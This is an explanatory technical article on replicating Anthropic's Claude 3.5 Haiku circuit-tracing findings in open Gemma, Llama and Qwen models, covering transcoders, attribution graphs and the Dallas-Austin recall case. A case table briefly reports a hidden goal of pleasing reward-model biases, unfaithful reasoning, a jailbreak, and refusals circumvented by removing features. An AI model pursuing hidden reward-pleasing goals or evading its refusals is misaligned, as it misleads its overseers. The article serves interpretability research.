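# Replicating the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit findings on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

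## What was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and how circuits are traced

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding the intermediate steps a language model takes between a prompt and its next word. Anthropic published two papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tries it on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and describes ten cases in which the researchers believed they could see part of a mechanism.

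Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on Haiku. Outside groups can instead look for the same mechanisms in models that anyone can download, chiefly small members of the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. This work addresses open questions that Lindsey and colleagues raised, including how the mechanisms appear in different models and how they change with scale. When researchers don't find a mechanism in a small open model, the model may be too small to have it or the tools may be too coarse to show it, among other possible reasons. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the tools do.

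### Inside a transformer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers.

An MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer works on one position at a time. It takes the residual stream there, passes it through many neurons and adds the result back. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. This nonlinearity makes an MLP hard to trace, because one cannot simply split its output into a share for each input.

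Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. A head's "QK circuit" computes the attention pattern, which is how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and its "OV circuit" determines what information moves between them. Once the pattern is fixed, the OV circuit is linear, and the method relies heavily on this.

Neurons are poor units of explanation because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. They therefore train a second network to recover features, which are directions in the model's activations that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or a state capital about to appear. Lindsey and colleagues admit the notion of a feature remains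 fuzzy.

### Training the transcoder

The second network is a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the better-known sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activations. A transcoder instead imitates the input-output behaviour of an MLP layer, so it can replace the MLP, including its nonlinearity.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP there. An encoder matrix turns the residual stream into feature activations:

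$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU is the activation function. It passes a value through unchanged when the value exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise, so most features are silent on most tokens. Decoder matrices then turn the active features into an estimate of the MLP output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

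The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer" because features at layer 3, for example, help to reconstruct the MLP output at layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the kind most outside groups have used, the sum has only one term, so $\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} a^{\ell}$.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps few features active:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

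Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The main findings on Haiku therefore come from the less accurate of the two transcoders, though it is still far larger than one a small research group would train.

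### From replacement model to attribution graph

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives the replacement model. Run on its own, it only roughly reproduces the original, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for the 18-layer model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the best CLT, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half the cases.

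For tracing, they therefore build a *local* replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They add to each layer's output the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and these differences become the error nodes of the graph. They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales its activations before each layer) at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that both models compute the output in the same way.

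What freezing buys is linearity. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, and so the direct effect of one feature on another has a definite value. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the weight of the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

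From left to right, the terms are the source's activation, the decoder vector it writes at each layer, the matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ that carries this output forward, and the target's encoder vector. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the model's Jacobian with all nonlinearities frozen. It sums over every path from the source's position and layer to the target's, where each step either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head's OV circuit. With a per-layer transcoder, the source has only one decoder vector, so the sum over layers disappears. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses this form on Gemma-3-4b-it.

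If a source has activation 4 and its weight to the target is 0.5, for example, it contributes 2 to the target's input. The contributions from all earlier features, input tokens and error nodes add up to the target's whole input before thresholding. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence can be traced back to an error node but no further.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. Call that matrix $A$. The total influence of one node on another over paths of every length is then

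$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Researchers studying open models sometimes also trim before this stage. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

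The same matrix yields the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces to input tokens rather than error nodes. On one sample prompt for the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), at 10 million features each. This gap matters for all work on open models that uses PLTs. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may misrepresent the original model, which may do that work layer by layer.

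*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how well the transcoder's output approximates the MLP's. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether the whole replacement model behaves like the original. The paper tests that separately by comparing the two models' output distributions and top predictions. A graph with a high replacement score can still come from a replacement model that would make errors if run on its own.

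After pruning, a person has to interpret the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts, but the only relevant information they carry here is that the word begins with D. The researchers group such features into one "supernode" and label it. The simplified graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each initial, and from those to features that promote "DAG". The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes one way to reduce the manual work, but in the Haiku papers people grouped the features using their own judgement.

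### Testing by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a group of features in the original model and measuring the effects downstream. In the acronym example, they set each group to the negative of its usual activation. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the "say _A" features at that strength barely changed the output, and it took five times the strength to see an effect.

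Interventions on features generally need to be strong. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values because switching them off had too little effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, which is a reasonable guess. However, a successful intervention of this strength may take the model well outside its normal operating range.

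Lindsey and colleagues use a procedure called "constrained patching", in which they compute the altered MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold them fixed, and let the rest of the model run. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of some word. Inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically, because the link between them is a fixed linear effect, so only the changes in C and in the word test the graph. The researchers therefore treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

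In general, the graphs predict such effects well but far from exactly. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. When the researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Claims about short chains of features are therefore better supported than claims about long ones.

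### The ten case studies

The table has one row for each Haiku case. The addition experiment comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and the rest come from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Case | Claim | Intervention and result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Features for Texas link "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut path | Swapping Texas features for California features changed the answer to "Sacramento" |
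| Rhyming couplets | Features for candidate rhymes are active before the line begins and shape its wording | Injecting a planned word made the line end in that word in 70% of cases, over 25 poems |
| Several languages | English, French and Chinese prompts share features for the core of the task | Swapping antonym for synonym features produced a synonym in the prompt's own language |
| Addition | One path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit | Suppressing the "ends in 6" features in 36+59 changed the answer from 95 to 98 |
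| Medical diagnosis | Features for an unnamed diagnosis, preeclampsia, lead to the follow-up question | Inhibiting them changed the suggested symptom to one typical of a rival diagnosis |
| Known and unknown names | "Can't answer" features are on by default, and features for known entities suppress them | Activating "known answer" features made the model name a sport for an unknown person |
| Refusal | Features for particular harms feed general "harmful request" features | Removing key groups of features circumvented a refusal |
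| Jailbreak | The model spells out "BOMB" without forming the features for a request to make one | Strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature at that word could trigger an immediate refusal |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Given a hint, the model derives an intermediate step from the suggested answer | Inhibiting features for the hint moved the model away from the step it had written |
| Hidden goal (a specially trained variant) | Features for reward-model biases are active throughout dialogues with the assistant | Inhibiting them cut the chance of a bias-pleasing verse from about 48% to 12% |

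In two of the cases, Anthropic also compared Haiku with a smaller model, which gave its first evidence on the effect of scale. The 18-layer model had similar families of addition features, but the features were less precise. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

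### Limits that Anthropic reported

Lindsey and colleagues present the cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call the published examples a sample biased by what their tools can detect. For the couplets, they found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. The general summary omits that qualification and states that Claude plans many words ahead. Anyone comparing an open model with Haiku needs to account for it, because finding these features in only about half of Haiku's poems makes a few failures in Gemma much less surprising.

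Unexplained error is sometimes a minor problem, but it can also make a behavior impossible to trace. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such prompts are very different from the text a transcoder trains on, so the fit is likely to be poor where a safety researcher might most want it to be good.

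Another limitation is that the method freezes attention patterns, so its graphs can't explain why the model attended to a particular word, even when that is the interesting part. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph correctly shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked back to that word. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows information arriving from option B but not how the model settled on that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

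Anthropic also reports that the graphs show only active features, so researchers will miss a feature that matters because it was suppressed, unless they already suspect it. Features can also be too narrow. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder is not better in every respect. The analysis is also slow. Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

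### Three grades of replication

"The finding replicated" can mean different things in different papers on open models. The two-step recall case illustrates three grades of replication.

Behavioural replication means that the open model does what Haiku did, such as answering "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Without this behaviour there is nothing to trace. But the behaviour alone is weak evidence that the model uses the same circuit, since it could have memorised the answer or reached it by a shortcut.

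Graph replication means that the open model's attribution graph contains the same kind of intermediate feature, connected in the same way. For example, features for Texas should sit between "Dallas" and "Austin". Whether a graph replicates depends on the transcoder and on the person who labels the features. A positive result is still a hypothesis about the original model. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the transcoder may have failed to learn the feature. Lindsey and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for the poems in which they found no planned words. The other is that Haiku does not always plan.

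Causal replication means that changing those features changes the output as it did in Haiku. For example, replacing the Texas features with California ones makes the model answer "Sacramento". This is the most important grade of replication, but the strength of the evidence varies. It is stronger if the intervention works at twice the normal activation rather than ten times, and if the model switches to the predicted answer rather than just becoming less likely to give the original one. Researchers can also get causal evidence without a transcoder or a graph by activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another, although patching alone does not identify the feature responsible.

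The number of prompts also matters at every grade. Replicating the result on a single Dallas prompt in Gemma would show that the mechanism can occur there too, but not how often it operates in Gemma or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

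## The open tools and how they differ from Anthropic's

On 29 May 2025, two months after the Haiku papers, Anthropic released code for drawing attribution graphs of open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, circuit-tracer, as part of the company's fellowship programme. Decode Research, which runs the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia, built a browser version. The first release covered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with only per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

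Other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a library called Attribute, which supports cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The interpretability company Goodfire kept its code internal but trained CLTs on GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, and described the results in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. In August 2025 Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, on what they had learned from this work. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists the accompanying releases, including CLT support in circuit-tracer and open CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma.

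### What circuit-tracer does

Circuit-tracer (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) implements the algorithm from the Haiku papers. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. It then prunes the resulting graph and shows it in the interface Anthropic built, where the user can label features, group them into supernodes and change their values to see how the output changes.

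The interventions in the Haiku case studies use constrained patching. circuit-tracer offers this as an option, but its default is a different procedure called iterative patching. "Inhibiting the Texas features" may therefore refer to somewhat different tests in different papers.

Tracing Gemma-2-2B requires a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory, which Google's Colab service provides for free. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. On Neuronpedia, anyone can trace Gemma-2-2B or Qwen3-4B without writing code. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report.

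Circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, however. It takes whatever set someone has already trained, and that is where the open tools differ most from Anthropic's.

### Which models can be traced

The table lists the main open transcoders, with Haiku's for comparison. The totals are the features per layer multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Type | Features per layer | Total features | Trained by |
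|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PLT (Gemma Scope) | 16K | 426K | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT | 16K | 426K | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT | 98K | 2.5M | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PLT | 131K | 2.1M | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT | 33K | 524K | Hanna and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | PLT | 164K (1.7B and up) | 4.6M (1.7B) to 6.6M (14B) | Hanna and colleagues |
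| Llama-3.1-8B | PLT | 33K or 131K | 1.0M or 4.2M | OpenMOSS |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLT (Gemma Scope 2) | 262K (1B and up) | 6.8M (1B) to 16M (27B) | Google DeepMind |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | not public | 30M | Anthropic |

The largest CLT for Gemma-2-2B has about a twelfth as many features as Haiku's, but it could still fit its model better. Anthropic has not said how large Haiku is, and a bigger model presumably needs more features. PLT totals overstate the number of distinct concepts, because a PLT may learn the same concept again at every layer, and each copy counts. Comparing the 16 million features for Gemma-3-27B directly with Haiku's 30 million is therefore misleading.

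Most of the models in the table have PLTs because CLTs are much larger. A PLT needs one decoder matrix per layer. A CLT needs one from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ for a model with $L$ layers. For Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers, that is 351 matrices instead of 26. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists their larger Gemma CLT at 98,000 features per layer. Each decoder vector has 2,304 numbers, so the decoders alone have roughly 80 billion parameters, compared with about 2 billion in the model itself.

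The training data also takes up a lot of storage. One billion tokens of activations from a 1B-parameter Llama need more than 130 terabytes, according to the joint report. Newer software has reduced such storage needs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer, about a million in all, in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics cards. They used 300 million tokens and compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

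The open tools still cover few larger models. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which describes version 0.5.0 as published from a fork of the main repository, lists Gemma 3 up to 27B but nothing for Llama 3.3 70B. It also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token.

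Transcoders may not suit mixture-of-experts models. One MLP layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder has only about twice as many features, which leaves it little room to separate what each neuron mixes together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, at the one layer of this model tested, transcoder features matched only about a quarter of the neurons. The paper advises against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models for now.

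The open tools have also made some progress on the frozen attention patterns that limited Anthropic's graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia can now add attention nodes to its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using components that the research group OpenMOSS trained. These nodes show which pairs of features made the model attend from one position to another. For most of the other open models, a graph still can't show why the model attended to a particular word.

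### Why CLTs usually score higher

Anthropic showed the gap in replacement score between CLTs and PLTs on one prompt with a private model, so the groups behind the joint report ran a larger comparison on GPT-2. They trained many transcoders on 100 million tokens each and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave each PLT about four times as many features per layer as each CLT so that the two had roughly the same number of parameters. They also compared transcoders at similar sparsity (the number of active features per token), because letting more features fire usually raises the score.

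CLTs generally outperformed PLTs, at least with a few hundred active features per token or fewer, the range in which a person can hope to read the graph. The researchers add that PLTs are "not dramatically worse". Tests on Llama-3.2-1B gave the same ordering. The gap is real, but on GPT-2 it seems smaller than Anthropic's single prompt suggests.

Part of the reason is that PLTs produce longer chains than CLTs do, like the seven-step one for Copenhagen. At every step, some of the incoming influence comes from error nodes. If that share were a tenth each time, 81% of the influence would be free of error after two steps, but only 48% after seven.

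This can't be the whole explanation, and the joint report lists the question as open. One hypothesis is that an MLP layer is partly linear, and that the cross-layer decoders carry information through that linear part. If so, a skip transcoder, which is a PLT with an added linear connection from input to output, should do about as well as a CLT with less compute. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP output more accurately than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores were mostly no better. They helped somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B, though less than CLTs did.

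The GPT-2 tests also showed that the replacement score can fall when the whole replacement model improves. The researchers trained one skip transcoder further to make the whole replacement model predict the same next tokens as GPT-2. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

CLTs produce shorter graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues warned that these may misrepresent the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports preliminary tests on the open CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B that give this warning some support. The features that rely most on writing to later layers tended to be those that least resemble anything in the model's own MLP.

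### When error nodes block a trace

If most of the influence on "Austin" comes from an error node at layer 12 on the word "Dallas", the graph shows that the MLP did something important there, but not what it did or what information it used. According to the joint report, error nodes are in many cases so prevalent that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so a correct answer at the end of the graph doesn't show that the graph captures the original's computation. The replacement score is a better guide. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports median scores for several open models, using up to 200 short prompts for each. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B both have a median of 0.66. In the Gemma 3 family, the median falls from 0.62 at 1B parameters to 0.49 at 27B. Qwen3 scores 0.49 at 8B and 0.40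 at 14B, so in a typical graph of the 14B model, 60% of the influence comes from error nodes.

The larger models thus have less complete graphs, possibly because Gemma 3 and Qwen3 transcoders have about the same number of features per layer at every model size, even though larger models are wider. A difference between the graphs of a small and a large Qwen model may therefore not reflect a difference in how they compute. Draye and colleagues report a score of about 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but scores are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the prompts and on how many features are active.

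A transcoder can mislead even when it reproduces the MLP's output well, because it can break up the geometry in which the model represents numbers. That geometry matters for addition.

### Many features are neurons in disguise

In October 2026, Stepan Shabalin and Piotrowski, one of circuit-tracer's two main developers, published evidence that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons, the units that features were meant to improve on. Their paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examines 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

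The test compares directions. In these models each neuron takes two readings of its input, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the gate. When neuron $i$ fires strongly, it responds mainly to one input direction: $W_{up,i} + W_{gate,i}$ if its activation is positive, or $W_{up,i} - W_{gate,i}$ if negative. It writes along $W_{down,i}$, with the same sign as its activation. A transcoder feature $f$ also has an input direction, its encoder, and an output direction, its decoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski call $f$ a neuron feature if both match the same neuron:

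$$\cos\!\left(W_{enc,f},\; W_{up,i} \pm W_{gate,i}\right) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(W_{dec,f},\; \pm W_{down,i}\right) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, so a match this close on both sides is very unlikely to be chance.

Neuron features fire far more often than other features, so their share of the dictionary (all the features at a layer) understates their importance. The table gives that share and their share of activations.

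| Model | Share of dictionary, two-thirds through the model (τ = 0.6) | Share of activations, same layer (τ = 0.6) | Share of activations, average over second half (τ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 38% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5% | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 83% | 55% |

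The paper's headline claim is that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers. This holds for most of the Gemma 3 and larger Qwen3 transcoders, but not quite for those of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the first two models that circuit-tracer supported. The paper is inconsistent about whether the transcoders it tested on those two models are CLTs or PLTs. In attribution graphs, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except Llama-3.2-1B's, where they make up about 38%. In early layers, their share is a third or less.

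Several tests suggest that the features that don't copy neurons are less sound than those that do, so the copying may not be harmless. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma-3-4B that differed only in their random starting values, then checked which features appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, so most of the additional features depended on the random start.

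Another test uses the Jacobian, which describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone matched this, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. This matters for attribution graphs because their edges are linear effects of this sort. If the MLP's own response doesn't support an edge into a feature, that edge may reflect the transcoder rather than the model.

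The recurrence figures come from TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. The case for the paper's title is weaker with JumpReLU, the activation function Anthropic used. About 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred with it, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, and the paper does not explain the many stable features that are not neurons. The Jacobian test also covers only small changes, whereas the interventions in circuit-tracing papers are usually large.

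Transcoders also do some things that neurons can't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers picked the Gemma-3-4B feature that best detected each one. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with essentially zero for neurons. At practical levels of sparsity, graphs built from Gemma Scope 2 features also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons. In one Gemma-3-4B example, a neuron fired on both "red" and "transparent", while a transcoder had features that fired only on "red".

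Researchers checking a Haiku finding on an open model would therefore benefit from looking up whether the features in the graph match neurons. If a "Texas" feature matches one, they can repeat the intervention on the neuron itself, without a transcoder. If it doesn't, the feature may still be real, but a second transcoder trained from a different random start would be a useful check. A second transcoder might also find a "Texas" feature that is missing from the first one's graph.

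## Two-step factual recall

A model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this about Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do both.

### The circuit in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph with two branches for this prompt. In one, features for the word "capital" activate a group they call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. In the other, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Both branches activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

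The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals. One branch therefore seems to represent which state is meant, and the other what kind of answer to give.

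To swap Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", found the California features, and put those into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. Haiku then output "Sacramento". Swaps to some other places also worked, but places that aren't US states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

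### The same prompt in Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and colleagues first demonstrate their circuit-tracer library on this prompt. In their labelled graph for Gemma-2-2B, they pin 21 features and sort 19 of them into five groups. The table shows the word on which each group is active and the layers of its features, with the model's layers numbered from 0 to 25.

| Group | Active on the word | Layers |
|---|---|---|
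| Capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by a place name | "is" | 18, 19 |
| Say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The Texas features are active on the word "Dallas", so the model identifies the state there, before the end of the prompt. But it has to produce "Austin" at "is", so attention must carry the information between the two positions. The graph can't explain this step. One of the Texas features, from layer 20, is also active on "is".

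Hanna and colleagues read the graph as the chain Dallas → Texas → Austin. The graph resembles Haiku's but has no "say Austin" group. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues does describe "say Austin" features in Gemma-2-2B, for the slightly different prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". There, Texas features come before "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths lead directly from Dallas to Austin, as in Haiku.

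It is unclear which transcoder produced the labelled graph. The paper says it was the CLT with 2.5 million features, but Neuronpedia lists the public graph that Hanna and colleagues link to under Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer. None of the graph's feature numbers exceeds 16,000, which is consistent with the smaller set. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which set they have loaded, because the same feature number refers to different features in each set.

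To test the chain, Hanna and colleagues used the Oakland prompt to find the California features, as Anthropic had done. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They chose a range late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. The table shows the model's most likely next words before and after these changes. A dash means the word was not among the top five.

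| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | – | 30.3% |
| San | – | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Texas | 4.1% | – |
| Fort | 3.6% | – |

These percentages are probably for the prompt ending "has its capital in", because the paper's chart uses that wording, although its text uses the wording with "is". In a later study, the same model gave "Austin" a probability of 30% for the "is" wording.

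This matches the result in Haiku and counts as causal replication on one prompt. However, the paper reports only the combined effect of suppressing Texas and adding California, so one can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in "Austin". The intervention is also strong, and the paper includes no control with unrelated features to show whether any disturbance of that size could have displaced "Austin".

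### How a shortcut can coexist with the two-step path

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a paper on multi-step recall, has a convenient notation for the problem. Call the starting entity $e_0$ (Dallas), the intermediate or "bridge" entity $e_1$ (Texas) and the answer $e_2$ (Austin). If $r_0$ maps a city to its state and $r_1$ maps a state to its capital, then

$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0))$$

A model could apply $r_0$ and then $r_1$. It could also have learned $r_1 \circ r_0$ as a single association from city to capital, in which case it can answer without representing Texas.

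Nothing forces a model to choose between these. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two mechanisms can both raise the score for "Austin" and their contributions add up. In the simplified terms of an attribution graph,

$$\text{logit}(\text{Austin}) = \underbrace{w_T\, a_T}_{\text{through Texas}} + \underbrace{w_D\, a_D}_{\text{directly from Dallas}} + \text{other contributions}$$

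where $a_T$ and $a_D$ are the activations of the Texas and Dallas features and $w_T$ and $w_D$ are their weights.

The obvious experiment is to suppress the Texas features and leave Dallas unchanged. If the model relies only on the shortcut, "Austin" should be unaffected. If it relies only on the two-step path, "Austin" should lose its advantage over other capitals. If it uses both, that advantage should shrink but not disappear.

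The result depends heavily on the strength of the intervention. Suppose the Texas path contributes 3 to the logit and the shortcut contributes 2. Setting the Texas features to zero leaves 2, the size of the shortcut. Multiplying them by −4 instead makes their contribution −12 and the total −10, which hides the shortcut's contribution. The 8.7% that remained for "Austin" in Gemma therefore doesn't measure the size of its shortcut.

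If swapping in California features makes the model output "Sacramento", the model has a working route from a state to its capital, and that route can override competing ones. The swap doesn't show how much the route contributes without the intervention.

Even setting features to zero gives only a rough estimate. If the transcoder captures only part of how the model represents Texas, the rest will still support "Austin" and will look like a shortcut. A direct edge in a graph is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because a Texas feature that the transcoder never learned can't appear as an intermediate step.

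### A hundred capitals in Gemma-2-2B

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested whether the intermediate step appears in prompts other than the Dallas example. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country, and traced each one in Gemma-2-2B with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. They pruned each graph heavily, keeping only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes.

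GPT-5 mini, rather than a person, labelled the graphs. It first described each feature using five texts that strongly activate the feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the descriptions.

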